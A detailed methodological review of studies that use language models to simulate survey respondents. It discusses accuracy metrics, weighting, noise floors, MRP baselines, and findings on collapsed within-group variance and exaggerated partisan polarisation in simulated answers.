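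Gong and colleagues also write that a low distance implies both a low mean difference and a low standard deviation difference. The claim about the mean follows from the proof, but the claim about the standard deviation is only roughly true. Suppose 90 percent of a cell choose the middle of five options and 5 percent choose each end, while the model puts everyone in the middle. The distance is 0.20 steps, the same as in the worked example, but the model's standard deviation is too low by 0.63 steps. The spread needs its own score because a model can completely miss small groups with extreme views and still get a good distance.

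### Correlations and percentage errors

Sanders and colleagues mainly scored GPT-3.5 by the correlation between its average answers and the survey's across groups. A correlation shows whether the model gets the order and relative spacing of the groups right, but not whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. If support in five groups is 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent and the model predicts 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is 20 points too high.

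To measure the level, they used the *mean absolute percentage error*, which divides each group's error by the survey's average answer. The result depends on which end of the scale is numbered 1. If the survey's average is 2 on a five-point scale and the model predicts 2.5, the error is 25 percent. If the options are numbered in reverse, the same answers become 4 and 3.5, and the error is 12.5 percent. The mean difference doesn't have this problem, because reversing the scale leaves the gap unchanged.

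### Scores for individual people

When a model answers as particular respondents, each answer is right or wrong. Shor and colleagues use three measures. *Percent correct* is the share of answers that match. *Proportionate reduction in error* compares the model with a rule that always predicts the majority answer:

(*E*₁ − *E*₂) ÷ *E*₁,

where *E*₁ is the number of mistakes the rule makes and *E*₂ the number the model makes. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the rule scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. The third measure is the correlation between predicted and real answers.

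A model can have a high percent correct without having learned anything about individuals. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people support a policy. Model A predicts that everyone supports it. Model B correctly identifies half of the 100 opponents but mistakes 50 supporters for opponents. Both models are 90% correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters predicted correctly | 900 of 900 | 850 of 900 |
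| Opponents predicted correctly | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Percent correct | 90% | 90% |
| Proportionate reduction in error | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | Undefined | 0.44 |
| Predicted support overall | 100% | 90% |

Both models are right 90 percent of the time, the same as the majority rule, so neither reduces the error. But Model B can tell some opponents from supporters, and its overall figure is exactly right. Only the correlation shows the first advantage, and it is undefined for Model A because that model's answer never varies. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, also separates the models, at 0 for Model A and 0.44 for Model B. Huang and Lee use a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on a scale.

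The same percent correct can reflect very different performance depending on how evenly opinion is split. A model that predicts 70 percent of people's answers correctly has a proportionate reduction in error of 0.40 when opinion is evenly split, 0.14 when it splits 65 to 35, and −2 when it splits 90 to 10. Readers can't see these differences in an average over many questions unless the researcher also reports how one-sided the answers were.

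*Survey Response Generation* compares models against a different rule, which shuffles the real answers at random among the respondents. This keeps the overall distribution but removes any link between people and their answers. On the 90–10 question, shuffled answers match the real ones 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time, which is easier to beat than the majority rule's 90 percent.

### Weighting inside a cell

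Gong and colleagues describe adding up individual responses within each cell but don't mention survey weights. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* gives an unweighted formula, which divides the number of valid answers for an option by the number of people with a valid answer to that question. Weighting adjustments for gender and race cancel out within a cell, but those for age, education and other traits still affect the cell's distribution.

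Suppose a cell is 60 percent graduates in the survey, while the same group in the population is 35 percent graduates. Seventy percent of the graduates support a policy, as do 50 percent of the others. Without weights, support in the cell is

0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 50 = 62 percent.

With each graduate weighted by 35/60 and each non-graduate by 65/40, it is

0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 50 = 57 percent.

Against the unweighted reference, a model that predicted the group's real opinion, 57 percent, would lose 5 points, and a model that predicted 62 percent, perhaps because graduates write more of the text that models learn from, would get a perfect score.

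If the weights within a cell average 1, the weighted share minus the unweighted share equals the covariance between weight and answer. Weighting therefore changes the share little unless opinion is closely related to the traits behind the weights. A researcher can compute the reference both ways in minutes. If a model's score changes noticeably between them, the weighted reference is better for a claim about the public.

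The weights reduce precision. In this example they have a design effect of 1.26, so a cell of 500 people gives about the same precision as 397 equally weighted people, and the standard error rises from 2.2 to 2.5 points. That increase is small compared with the 5-point error the weights remove. In a very small cell with a few large weights, the loss of precision could outweigh the gain. The example assumes that the weights correct the share of graduates within the cell, which the CES weights may not do.

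### The noise floor

Even a model that predicted a group's true opinion would not match the survey exactly, because the survey interviewed only some of the group. The score such a model would get is the *noise floor*. For a yes-or-no question with true support *t* and *n* equally weighted respondents, the standard error of the survey's figure is √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*). With 500 respondents and evenly divided opinion, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 1.8 points.

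Averaging over more cells doesn't remove the effect of sampling noise. The survey's figure is too high in some cells and too low in others, but these errors don't cancel because the scores use absolute differences. Over many cells of 500 respondents, a perfect model would have an average error of 1.8 points, a model that is always 1 point off would have 2.0, and one that is always 5 points off would have 5.0. Noise therefore makes a good model hard to distinguish from a perfect one, though it barely affects a poor model's score.

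Squared errors are easier to correct, because sampling noise adds to them. If a model's root-mean-square error is 5.5 points in cells with a standard error of 2.2, the part due to the model is √(5.5² − 2.2²), or 5.0 points. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* also removes sampling noise before it reports how accurate models are for subgroups.

Longer scales have no formula as simple as the one for percentages, so researchers estimate the floor from the data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) resamples its human answers with replacement 100 times and averages the samples' earth mover's distance from the original answers. It gives typical values of about 0.1 for this floor and 0.2 for a guess that spreads answers evenly over the scale. A model that scored 0.15 would therefore be halfway between the even guess and the floor, which is hard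 to see from the raw score alone.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate* (2025) instead splits its human sample in half and measures the distance between the halves. The halves were 0.05 apart on a scale of belief in a just world, while predictions from language models, averaged over many settings, were 0.19 from the human answers. On a second scale the figures were 0.03 and 0.07. A model could be as close to the survey as one half is to the other and still have room to improve, because each half has only half the people and both contain noise. The difference between the halves is therefore typically twice the full sample's own sampling error.

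None of these methods detects bias. If liberals on YouGov's panel differ from other liberals, both halves of the sample will differ from the public in the same way, and so will every new sample drawn from the panel. The next table shows how the two kinds of error combine when opinion is evenly divided and the survey has a 3-point bias, about the size of its October 2024 miss on each candidate.

| Respondents in the cell | Standard error | Average miss for a perfect model, no bias | Survey's typical total error with a 3-point bias |
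|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 0.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 60,000 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |

Increasing the sample from 121 people to 3,000 nearly eliminates the noise but leaves the 3 points of bias. When weights are unequal, the first column is the effective sample size, so real cells need more people to reach these figures.

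### What a model should beat

A distance of 0.20 steps is hard to interpret without a simpler method's score for comparison. The simplest baseline gives every option an equal share. In the worked example, it assigns 20 percent to each of the five options and is 0.35 steps from the survey, so the model's distance is 43 percent lower. But the baseline's standard deviation is off by only 0.10 steps, half the model's error. On a yes-or-no question, the baseline always predicts 50 percent, which is hard to beat when opinion is closely divided and very easy to beat when it isn't.

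A tougher baseline predicts the national distribution for every group. Suppose 55 percent of the country supports a policy, with 90 percent support among liberals and 20 percent among conservatives. The national figure is off by 35 points for each group, so a model that captures even part of this ideological divide will do better. Men and women may differ by only 2 or 3 points on the same policy, so the national figure is already very accurate for both, and a model can score well on gender just because there is little difference to predict.

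*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* expresses accuracy as a number of people interviewed. In the simplest case, with *t* as true support, that number is

*n* = *t*(1 − *t*) ÷ (mean squared error),

so a model with a typical error of 5 points on an evenly divided question is worth 100 respondents. For twenty groups in the General Social Survey, knowing only the overall result was worth 36 members of the group. Three small models without that information were worth between 5 and 8. A researcher with a national poll in hand would have done better to ignore those models and assume that every group agreed with the nation.

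For questions that the CES repeats, the previous survey is an obvious baseline, because it is free and opinion on most long-running issues changes slowly. Each survey interviews new people, so two surveys with 500 people in a cell would typically differ by about 3.2 points even if nobody had changed their mind. Past results are still very informative. When *Multivariate MRP* added each state's party shares from an earlier CES to its model, its error on the share of Independents fell by about 25 percent. A language model that can't beat the last survey on a repeated question adds nothing to it, however good its score. This baseline isn't available for new questions, where a prediction would be most useful.

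The most demanding baseline is a small human sample extended by *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP). First, a statistical model estimates support for every combination of traits such as state, age, gender, race and education. It moves the estimates for groups with few respondents toward the average. If a poll reached only ten Hispanic people and none of them supported a policy, for example, the model would estimate low support among Hispanics, but not zero. Second, the researcher weights each combination by its size in the census:

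estimate = Σ *N*ⱼ *θ*ⱼ ÷ Σ *N*ⱼ,

where *N*ⱼ is the number of people with combination *j* and *θ*ⱼ is their estimated support.

*Chapter 1 Introduction to MRP* demonstrates MRP on the 2018 CES, using a question about letting employers refuse to cover abortion in their insurance plans. It draws 5,000 respondents at random and estimates support among people with each of 12,000 combinations of traits. The resulting national estimate is 43.3 percent, compared with 43.4 percent among all of the nearly 60,000 respondents. The raw sample of 5,000 gives 43.1 percent, so MRP barely changes the national estimate. It helps much more in states with few respondents, where the raw percentages are erratic.

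The same chapter then draws a sample with too many older people, men and residents of Republican states. MRP corrects part of the error. This is a fairly easy test, since the traits that distort the sample are the ones MRP adjusts for. MRP would work less well on a sample that was unusual in some way the census doesn't measure.

*Multivariate MRP* provides a harder test and a target for language models. It repeatedly draws 2,000 people from about 170,000 CES respondents and estimates opinion on six issues in every state. The average error is about 3.5 points for a whole state and about 4 points for the Democrats, Republicans or Independents within it. At the CES's 2025 price, 2,000 interviews would cost $28,000, so a language model that did slightly worse could still be useful to someone who can't afford a poll.

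MRP also needs a separate model for every question, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls*, so the 84 questions that Gong and colleagues used would require 84 models. Their cells also depend on ideology, which the census doesn't record, so a researcher would first have to estimate how many people of each age, race and education level are liberal or conservative. *Multivariate MRP* solves the same problem for party by estimating party and opinion together.

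The comparison also favors MRP because, in these tests, the small sample comes from the same survey as the reference and so has the same selection bias. That bias can count against a language model but never against MRP. For a fair comparison, the 2,000 people would have to come from a different panel or polling firm.

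## Results when models predict the answers of demographic groups

In 2023, Sanders and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on seven questions from the 2022 CES. They chose questions whose answers varied fairly strongly with traits such as age and gender and less than usual with ideology, so that a model couldn't do well just by assuming that liberals and conservatives disagree. Ideology was still the strongest influence on people's answers, and GPT-3.5 predicted its effects much better than those of age or gender.

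### What GPT-3.5 got right and wrong

The table compares GPT-3.5's average answers with the survey's across five ideological groups, from very liberal to very conservative, on six of the seven questions.

| Question | Correlation | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all abortions | 0.98 | 6% |
| Approval of the Supreme Court | 0.97 | About 10% or less |
| Feeling safe around the police | 0.93 | 38% |
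| Background checks for gun buyers under 21 | 0.91 | 29% |
| More fossil fuel production and gas exports | 0.86 | 23% |
| Importing prescription drugs | 0.67 | 31% |

High correlations are easier to get here than they seem, because each is calculated from only five data points. Suppose support for a policy falls steadily from 90 percent among the very liberal to 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent in the other groups, and a model predicts 100, 100, 50, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.95, even though the model is off by 30 percentage points for two groups. GPT-3.5 made this kind of mistake on drug imports and background checks, where it predicted a sharp break between liberals and conservatives but the survey shows a gradual change. On the police question, it put the groups in the right order but exaggerated how unsafe liberals feel.

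GPT-3.5 missed several differences that had nothing to do with ideology. It did not predict that older respondents feel much safer around the police than younger ones, that younger respondents are less keen on producing fossil fuels, or that women are more likely than men to oppose drug imports. It overestimated the gender gap on the abortion ban, predicting one about half as large as the gap between ideologies when the real one was far smaller. Many people would probably make the same guess, since abortion is closely associated with women's rights.

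GPT-3.5 failed most clearly on the seventh question, which asked whether the United States should stay out of the war in Ukraine. Berger and colleagues report that its simulated liberals wrongly opposed American involvement, while its simulated conservatives were hawkish. They add that most political experts would have expected this division at the start of the decade. The prompt mentioned Russia's 2022 invasion, but the model's training text contained nothing about the reported war crimes or President Biden's vocal support for Ukraine. The replies showed no sign of this gap, because their arguments were coherent and politically familiar.

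### Two ways to ask GPT-4o-mini

Gong and colleagues used a later model, GPT-4o-mini, and many more questions. Their 84 questions from the 2022 survey cover ten topics, from abortion and guns to federal spending and the war in Ukraine. With twenty demographic groups, that makes 1,680 combinations of question and group.

In their single-individual prompt, they gave the model a policy proposal and an answer scale, and asked for the opinion of a person "selected at random" from a group such as politically liberal white women. They asked for one sentence about the beliefs behind the person's position, followed by a number on the scale. They sent this prompt twenty times for each combination, 33,600 times in all.

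Their direct prompt describes the same group, proposal and scale, but asks what percentage of the group would choose each position. They tried four versions, with or without a one-sentence justification, and with or without a reminder that the distribution needn't be symmetric or use every option. For the comparison with simulated individuals, they chose the version with a justification and no reminder, which is closest to the single-individual prompt. It took 1,680 requests, a twentieth as many as simulating individuals.

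### Direct predictions came closer

The direct prediction had a smaller earth mover's distance from the survey than the simulated individuals did in 1,299 of the 1,680 combinations (77.3 percent), and a smaller mean difference in 1,222 (72.7 percent). On average, its distance was 0.107 lower and its mean was closer to the survey's by 10.4 percent of the answer scale. Direct predictions had an average distance of about 0.090, so the simulated individuals must have averaged about 0.20.

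Gong and colleagues give a range of 0.100 to 0.113 for the difference in distance, which is probably too narrow. All twenty cells for a question share its wording and subject, so if direct prompting works well in one cell, it will tend to work well in many of the others. The 1,680 combinations therefore contain less information than 1,680 unrelated tests would. If the differences within a question had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the range would be about three times as wide, from roughly 0.09 to 0.13, but the advantage would still be clear.

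The methods differed most in spread. On average, the standard deviation was 0.042 too high for the direct predictions and 0.423 too low for the simulated individuals. For comparison, a group that splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question has a standard deviation of 0.49. In many combinations, all twenty simulated individuals gave the same answer.

### Why simulated individuals agree too much

When asked for the answer of a random member of a group, GPT-4o-mini strongly favors the group's most likely answer. Each request is separate, so the model can't balance a reply against earlier ones. If 60% of a group are supporters and 40% are opponents, twenty requests therefore produce twenty supporters. Twenty people drawn at random from that group would include about twelve supporters and eight opponents, and the chance that all twenty would agree is 0.6²⁰ + 0.4²⁰, or about one in 27,000.

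If a model always gives the majority answer to a yes-or-no question, its error equals the percentage of people who gave the other answer. The next table compares this error with the error from a hypothetical model that predicts the percentages directly but is always 10 points too close to an even split.

| Support in the group | Simulated individuals | Miss | Direct prediction | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
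| 60% | 100% | 40 points | 50% | 10 points |
| 75% | 100% | 25 points | 65% | 10 points |
| 90% | 100% | 10 points | 80% | 10 points |
| 98% | 100% | 2 points | 88% | 10 points |

Simulated individuals do better in nearly unanimous groups, where there is little disagreement to leave out. Gong and colleagues found that direct prompting predicted too much disagreement in highly united groups, and that simulated individuals were sometimes closer. A pollster would need to know beforehand that a group was nearly unanimous to use this. If the model picks the wrong side in a closely divided group, its prediction is off by more than 50 points.

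The lack of spread within groups also distorts comparisons between them. If 60 percent of one group and 90 percent of another support a policy, the model predicts 100 percent for both, and a 30-point difference disappears. If the figures are 45 and 55 percent, it predicts 0 and 100, and a 10-point difference becomes a 100-point one. The same effect probably produced GPT-3.5's sharp divisions between liberals and conservatives.

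The problem was harder to see in 2023 because Sanders and colleagues compared whole distributions only after combining the ideological groups. If everyone in three of five equally large groups supports a policy and everyone in the other two opposes it, the combined result is a realistic-looking 60–40 split, even though nobody disagrees within any group.

Direct prompting avoids the problem because the model only has to write "60" and "40", without producing any random variation. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages that three open models state with the probabilities the models assign to each answer when they reply as a typical group member. On the World Values Survey, entropy, the paper's measure of spread, was 0.77 for the human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the answer probabilities.

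The stated percentages matched the shape of a group's answer distribution better, but they weren't clearly better at identifying its most common answer. For 37 percent of the questions, a model's stated percentages and its answer probabilities gave different most likely answers. A good score for direct prompting therefore doesn't mean that the same model can convincingly play a member of the group.

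Liu and colleagues also found a reason for caution about direct predictions. They compared one model's stated percentages with opinion in 66 countries and regions, without naming any country in the prompt. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is spread almost evenly over the options, so any fairly even prediction matches it well. Some of direct prompting's advantage on the CES could likewise come from spread-out predictions. Gong and colleagues don't report how an even split over the options would have scored, which would have helped test this.

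Other researchers have found the same difference between the methods. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) simulated people separately, based on 2,414 World Values Survey respondents, and their choices concentrated on a single option. Asking the model once to state the whole distribution preserved a realistic spread. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which covers nine tasks from behavioral science, stated distributions also tended to be more accurate than simulated ones. The main exception was models trained specifically to imitate human behavior, such as Centaur-70B, which ranked second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones.

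The gap between direct prompting and simulated panels is smaller for the best current models, at least when the simulated people differ from one another. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compared direct prompting with panels of sixteen different personas on older surveys. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23.2 respondents with direct prompting and 22.0 as a panel, so the panel's typical error was only about 3 percent larger. For GPT-6.1-sol the figures were 20.3 and 16.0, so the panel's error was 13 percent larger. Sixteen different personas produce some disagreement by themselves, whereas Gong and colleagues repeated one description twenty times.

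Newer models can still produce far too little disagreement within a group. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had GPT-6.1-sol answer 14 policy questions as people with known demographics, party and ideology. The standard deviation of its answers within each party was only 41 percent of the human figure, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was more than twice as wide as the real one. Two much smaller open models came closer to the human figures on both measures. The study used a single survey of online workers, and GPT-6.1-sol answered all of a person's questions in one reply at a low reasoning setting, so the result may not hold for other setups.

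Simulated individuals remain useful for some purposes. A researcher can ask one to explain an answer, or show it a campaign message and ask again, which isn't possible with a list of percentages. Gong and colleagues mention these uses, but they didn't test whether the explanations or changed answers resemble those of real people.

### Which groups the model misses

To see where direct prompting worked best, Gong and colleagues fitted a regression that separates the effect of each trait from the effects of the question and the other traits. The figures below are differences from a comparison group: moderates for ideology, white people for race and men for gender. In the last column, a positive figure means the model overstated a group's disagreement more than the comparison group's.

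| Group | Distance | Mean difference | Standard deviation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | +0.016 | +0.065 | −0.016 |
| Conservative | +0.015 | +0.046 | +0.018 |
| Liberal | +0.003 | +0.008 | +0.032 |
| Very liberal | −0.002 | +0.013 | +0.027 |
| Non-white | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.019 |
| Women | +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Average over all predictions | 0.090 | 0.147 | 0.046 |

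GPT-4o-mini was least accurate for conservatives. On a scale from 0 to 100, the error in its average answer was 6.5 points larger for very conservative groups than for moderates, and 1.3 points larger for very liberal groups than for moderates. These figures don't show whether the model's answers for conservatives were too conservative, too liberal, or each on different questions.

The model was about equally accurate for both genders and both racial categories, though it overstated disagreement somewhat more among white people. This doesn't show that it predicts gender or racial differences well, because there may be little difference to predict.

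The non-white category can also hide errors. Suppose it consists of two groups of equal size, and 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second support a policy. A model that predicts 60 percent support for the whole category gets a perfect score, even if it would have predicted 50 percent for the first group and 70 percent for the second.

Changing the prompt's instructions had little effect. Asking for a justification lowered the average distance by 0.003 and made the predicted spread slightly more accurate and the mean slightly less accurate. The reminder about the shape of the distribution increased the mean difference by 0.009 and had no other significant effect. Neither instruction changed the wording of the survey question. Shor and colleagues, who tested 18 models mainly on individual respondents, report severe sensitivity to prompt wording, so the small effects here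 may not extend to other models or prompts.

The evidence about topics is weaker. Gong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini did better than average on abortion and on attitudes about race and gender. They infer this from numerical features of the question text that correlate with both the topic and the error, but the correlations with these topics are only 0.43 and 0.48. Average errors by topic would have been more direct evidence, and would also have shown whether GPT-4o-mini, whose training text extends to October 2023, avoided the mistake that GPT-3.5 made about Ukraine.

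### Forecasting the error

A pollster using a model on a new question has no survey result to check the prediction against. Gong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the model's error from information available before querying it: the question text, the group, the number of answer options and the prompt version.

They first converted each question into 100 numbers that represent its meaning, using an OpenAI text-embedding model. Questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. Leaving out the terms for the options and the prompt, their best regression has the form

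forecast error = *a* + Σ *b*ⱼ*g*ⱼ + Σ *c*ₖ*x*ₖ + Σ *d*ⱼₖ*g*ⱼ*x*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ are the 100 numbers and *g*ⱼ are six indicators for the group, such as 1 for women and 0 for men. The last sum lets the effect of a question's subject differ between groups, so the forecast can be worse for conservatives on climate policy, say, without being worse for them on everything. The method, Bayesian ridge regression, keeps the coefficients small to avoid fitting accidental patterns.

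They measured the quality of the forecasts by

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*e* − *ê*)² ÷ Σ(*e* − *ē*)²,

where *e* is the actual error, *ê* the forecast and *ē* the average error. Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasting the average every time scores 0. On test data, the regression scored 0.526 for the earth mover's distance, 0.268 for the mean difference and 0.687 for the standard deviation difference. Without the last sum in the formula, the scores were only 0.312, 0.175 and 0.378.

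Gong and colleagues split the data by question, so all the groups for a question are in the same set, either training or test. There are 84 questions and 100 numbers to describe each one, enough to identify every question. If the same question appeared in both sets with different groups, the regression could simply learn how hard that question was.

This is the right kind of split for new questions, but it probably still makes the task too easy. The CES asks many questions in batteries, which are lists of similar items such as several proposals about abortion. One item from a battery can be in the training set and another in the test set, and the answer to one can help a model predict the other. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* reports that when the prompt included the real answer to one item of a battery, the strongest models' predictions for the other items were worth more than five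 times as many respondents as without it. A stricter test would leave out whole topics, which is closer to what a pollster faces when a new issue comes up.

The test set is also small. If it contained a fifth of the questions, a common choice, it would have only 17, and the scores would depend heavily on which questions were chosen. The reported training score for the distance is lower than the test score (0.474 against 0.526), which is unusual. The training scores probably come from repeated splits within the training data, because some of those for simulated individuals are negative. A negative score means the model did worse than predicting the average, which a ridge regression with a constant term can't do on the data it was fitted to.

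The forecasts are more useful for the distance than for the mean difference. The mean difference varies across combinations with a standard deviation of 14 points, and a forecast with an *R*² of 0.268 reduces that uncertainty to about 12 points (14 × √(1 − 0.268)). If it predicts a miss of 15 points, the actual miss could easily be 3 or 27. The forecast also doesn't indicate whether the model's prediction is too high or too low, so a pollster can't use it to correct the result.

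A forecast of the model's error could still help a pollster decide where to spend money on interviews. Gong and colleagues suggest relying on the model when the predicted error is low and interviewing people when it is high. Berger and colleagues had proposed a similar AI system that asks for human respondents when it is uncertain. The potential gain is large because errors vary so much between questions. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, the worst tenth of the questions caused about half of Claude Fable 5.2's total squared error on older surveys, so a pollster who could find those questions and poll them properly would remove about half of the error.

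Checking predictions against a second model is a poor way to find large errors. When Claude Fable 5.2 was off by more than 5 points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. An error forecast doesn't rely on comparing models, but it requires human answers to many earlier questions, and the pollster would have to refit it for each new model.

Forecasting the error failed for simulated individuals. Every test score was negative, from −0.091 to −0.448, so the average error was a more accurate guess than the forecast. The lack of variation in the simulated answers may explain this. When a group is closely divided, a small change in opinion can switch the predicted answer from 100 percent support to none, and a regression whose predictions change gradually can't follow such jumps. Gong and colleagues tried only a few forecasting methods, so a better one might still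 work.

### Tests of newer models

The figures for direct prompting on the CES come from one small model, now far behind the best ones, and a survey whose results were published before the model's training ended. Gong and colleagues said they would repeat the study on the 2024 CES, but they do not appear to have published results by early December 2026. *Whom to Query for What* uses the 2024 survey, but for a different purpose.

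The closest test of current models uses another YouGov survey, the weekly poll for *The Economist*. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* had eleven GPT and Claude models predict how twenty groups of registered voters answered 246 questions. The groups included demographic, ideological and party categories. The questions were from October and early November 2026, after the models' training had ended.

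| Source of the prediction | Worth in group members | Equivalent error on an evenly divided question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna, the weakest model | 6 | 20 points |
| Real national result, used for every group | 15 | 13 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model | 27 | 10 points |

Five of the eleven models predicted demographic groups' answers more accurately than the national result did, but none did so for broad groups such as men and women. For those groups, the national result was as accurate as a survey of 179 group members, and the best model was as accurate as a survey of 34. On an evenly divided question, those sample sizes correspond to errors of about 4 and 9 percentage points.

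The models did much better when the prompt included the real national result. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for the twenty groups were then as accurate as surveying 163 group members, up from 27 without it. For GPT-6-luna, the equivalent number rose from 6 to 36.

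## Results when models imitate particular respondents

Shor and colleagues gave each model a profile of each of the 17,673 respondents, listing the person's demographic traits, party and ideology, and had it answer the 30 issue questions from the 2021 CES as that person. Each model gave about 530,000 answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, takes about 9 hours per 1,000 respondents on one consumer graphics card, or nearly a week for the whole survey.

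Unlike the group tests, this design compares real and simulated answers for the same people, so a mismatch between two samples can't cause the errors.

The study is a working draft from January 2026, and several sections are still empty. The abstract mentions 18 models, but the results tables have about 30 rows. Two Claude rows have nearly identical scores and are probably for the same model.

### How often the answers matched

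Claude 3 Haiku did best, matching 72.1 percent of respondents' answers. Twenty of the 30 rows lie between 69 and 72.1 percent, and the weakest model, Granite 4 Tiny, matched 60.5 percent.

Claude 3 Haiku made 35 percent fewer errors than a rule that always guesses the majority answer, but the rule was probably a weak baseline. Claude 3 Haiku's error rate was 27.9 percent, which implies that the rule's was 27.9 ÷ (1 − 0.346) = 42.7 percent, so the rule was right only 57 percent of the time. That is surprisingly low, because many of these questions have clear majorities. In GPT-3.5's simulated answers, the average majority was 68 percent. Shor and colleagues probably combined the answers to all 30 questions before finding the majority, in which case the rule gives the same answer to every question. A rule that used each question's own majority would be harder to beat. If it were right 65 percent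 of the time, Claude 3 Haiku would make only 20 percent fewer errors.

Part of a model's accuracy therefore comes from predicting which policies are popular. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separated this from accuracy about individuals in four other datasets. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions, then calculated the squared correlation between the remainders. It ranged from 1.8 to 10.8 percent and was highest for the ANES, a political survey. Reassigning the predictions to other people in one of the datasets reduced this figure almost to zero, so the models did use the profiles. But in all four datasets, predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

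*When Synthetic Users Fail* reports a similar result for the General Social Survey. It compares four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits, and the best models only tied with the table. Shor and colleagues have no such baseline, so their 72 percent doesn't show that a language model predicts CES respondents better than a lookup table would.

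The models also rated their confidence in each answer, and for some models these ratings helped identify which answers were correct. Exaone 3.5 32B marked 40 percent of its answers as high confidence and got 81 percent of them right, which implies about 60 percent accuracy on the rest. GPT-5 mini marked 89 percent as high confidence, and those answers were barely more accurate than its answers overall. Even when the ratings are informative, a pollster can't keep only the high-confidence answers, because people whose answers are hard to predict are also part of the public.

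### Errors that cancel between the parties

The models' errors about individuals did not fully cancel out in the totals, which matter more to pollsters. The average error in overall support across the 30 questions ranged from 8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 points for Tulu 3 8B. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash missed by 30 points on its worst question. The table gives median errors, which are less affected by a few questions with very large errors.

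| Model | Answers matched | Median error, everyone | Median error, Democrats | Median error, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 8 points | 12 points | 24 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.6% | 7 points | 12 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.5% | 10 points | 11 points | 19 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.9% | 9 points | 10 points | 29 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 65.1% | 22 points | 14 points | 28 points |
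| Granite 4 Tiny | 60.5% | 23 points | 21 points | 25 points |

Every model had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. All except GPT-5 mini also had a larger error for Republicans than for Independents.

Most of the better models predict national opinion more accurately than the opinion of either party. Suppose a sample is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 75 percent of the Democrats and 35 percent of the Republicans support a policy. A model that predicts 95 and 10 percent misses by 20 points for one party and 25 for the other. Because these errors mostly cancel, its national figure is 52.5 percent, only 2.5 points below the real 55. GPT-3.5's errors cancel in the same way. Its average error was 10 points for all respondents, but 18 for Democrats, 17 for Independents and 30 for Republicans. The average of those three errors, weighted by group size, is 21 points,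 so about half of the error disappears in the national total.

### Party stereotypes

To find out which traits the models relied on, Shor and colleagues fitted the same regression to the real answers and to the simulated ones. In its simplest form, the regression for a question is

support = *a* + *b*₁ × party + *b*₂ × ideology + *b*₃ × race + …,

with every trait scaled from 0 to 1. The weight *b*₁ is then the difference in support between the two ends of the party scale among people who are otherwise alike. If *b*₁ is −0.3 for the real answers and −0.6 for the simulated ones, party matters twice as much in the simulation as it does among the respondents. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party on every issue, with much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. They describe this as stereotyping.

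A model could produce this pattern even if its estimates of each party's opinions were accurate. Models answering as individuals tend to give a group's most likely answer every time (see the previous section). In this invented example, the model's estimates match the true percentages exactly, and it always picks the more likely answer.

| Group | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic women | 72% | 100% |
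| Democratic men | 68% | 100% |
| Republican women | 32% | 0% |
| Republican men | 28% | 0% |
| Gap between parties | 40 points | 100 points |
| Gap between women and men | 4 points | 0 points |

The party gap more than doubles and the gender gap vanishes, so a regression would show a model that uses party and ignores gender.

That can't be the whole explanation, however, because the models also overstate how closely opinion follows party. Bang and colleagues drew two open models' answers at random from the probabilities the models gave each option, so a 70 percent chance of "support" produced "support" 70 percent of the time. Within each party, answers from one of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, varied 83 to 91 percent as much as people's, but party still explained 2.5 to 3.2 times as much of the variation in its answers as in people's. Across all three models in the study, opinions on unrelated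 issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports an extreme case in which political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers.

Over-reliance on party makes the simulated public look more polarized. Shor and colleagues measured this with an item response model, which uses all 30 answers to place each person on a single left–right scale. In 26 of 27 rows, simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than the real ones. The draft reports percentages from 22 to 324 without defining them, but they appear to be increases over the real gap. If so, the median of 262 percent for commercial cloud models would make the simulated gap 3.6 times the real one.

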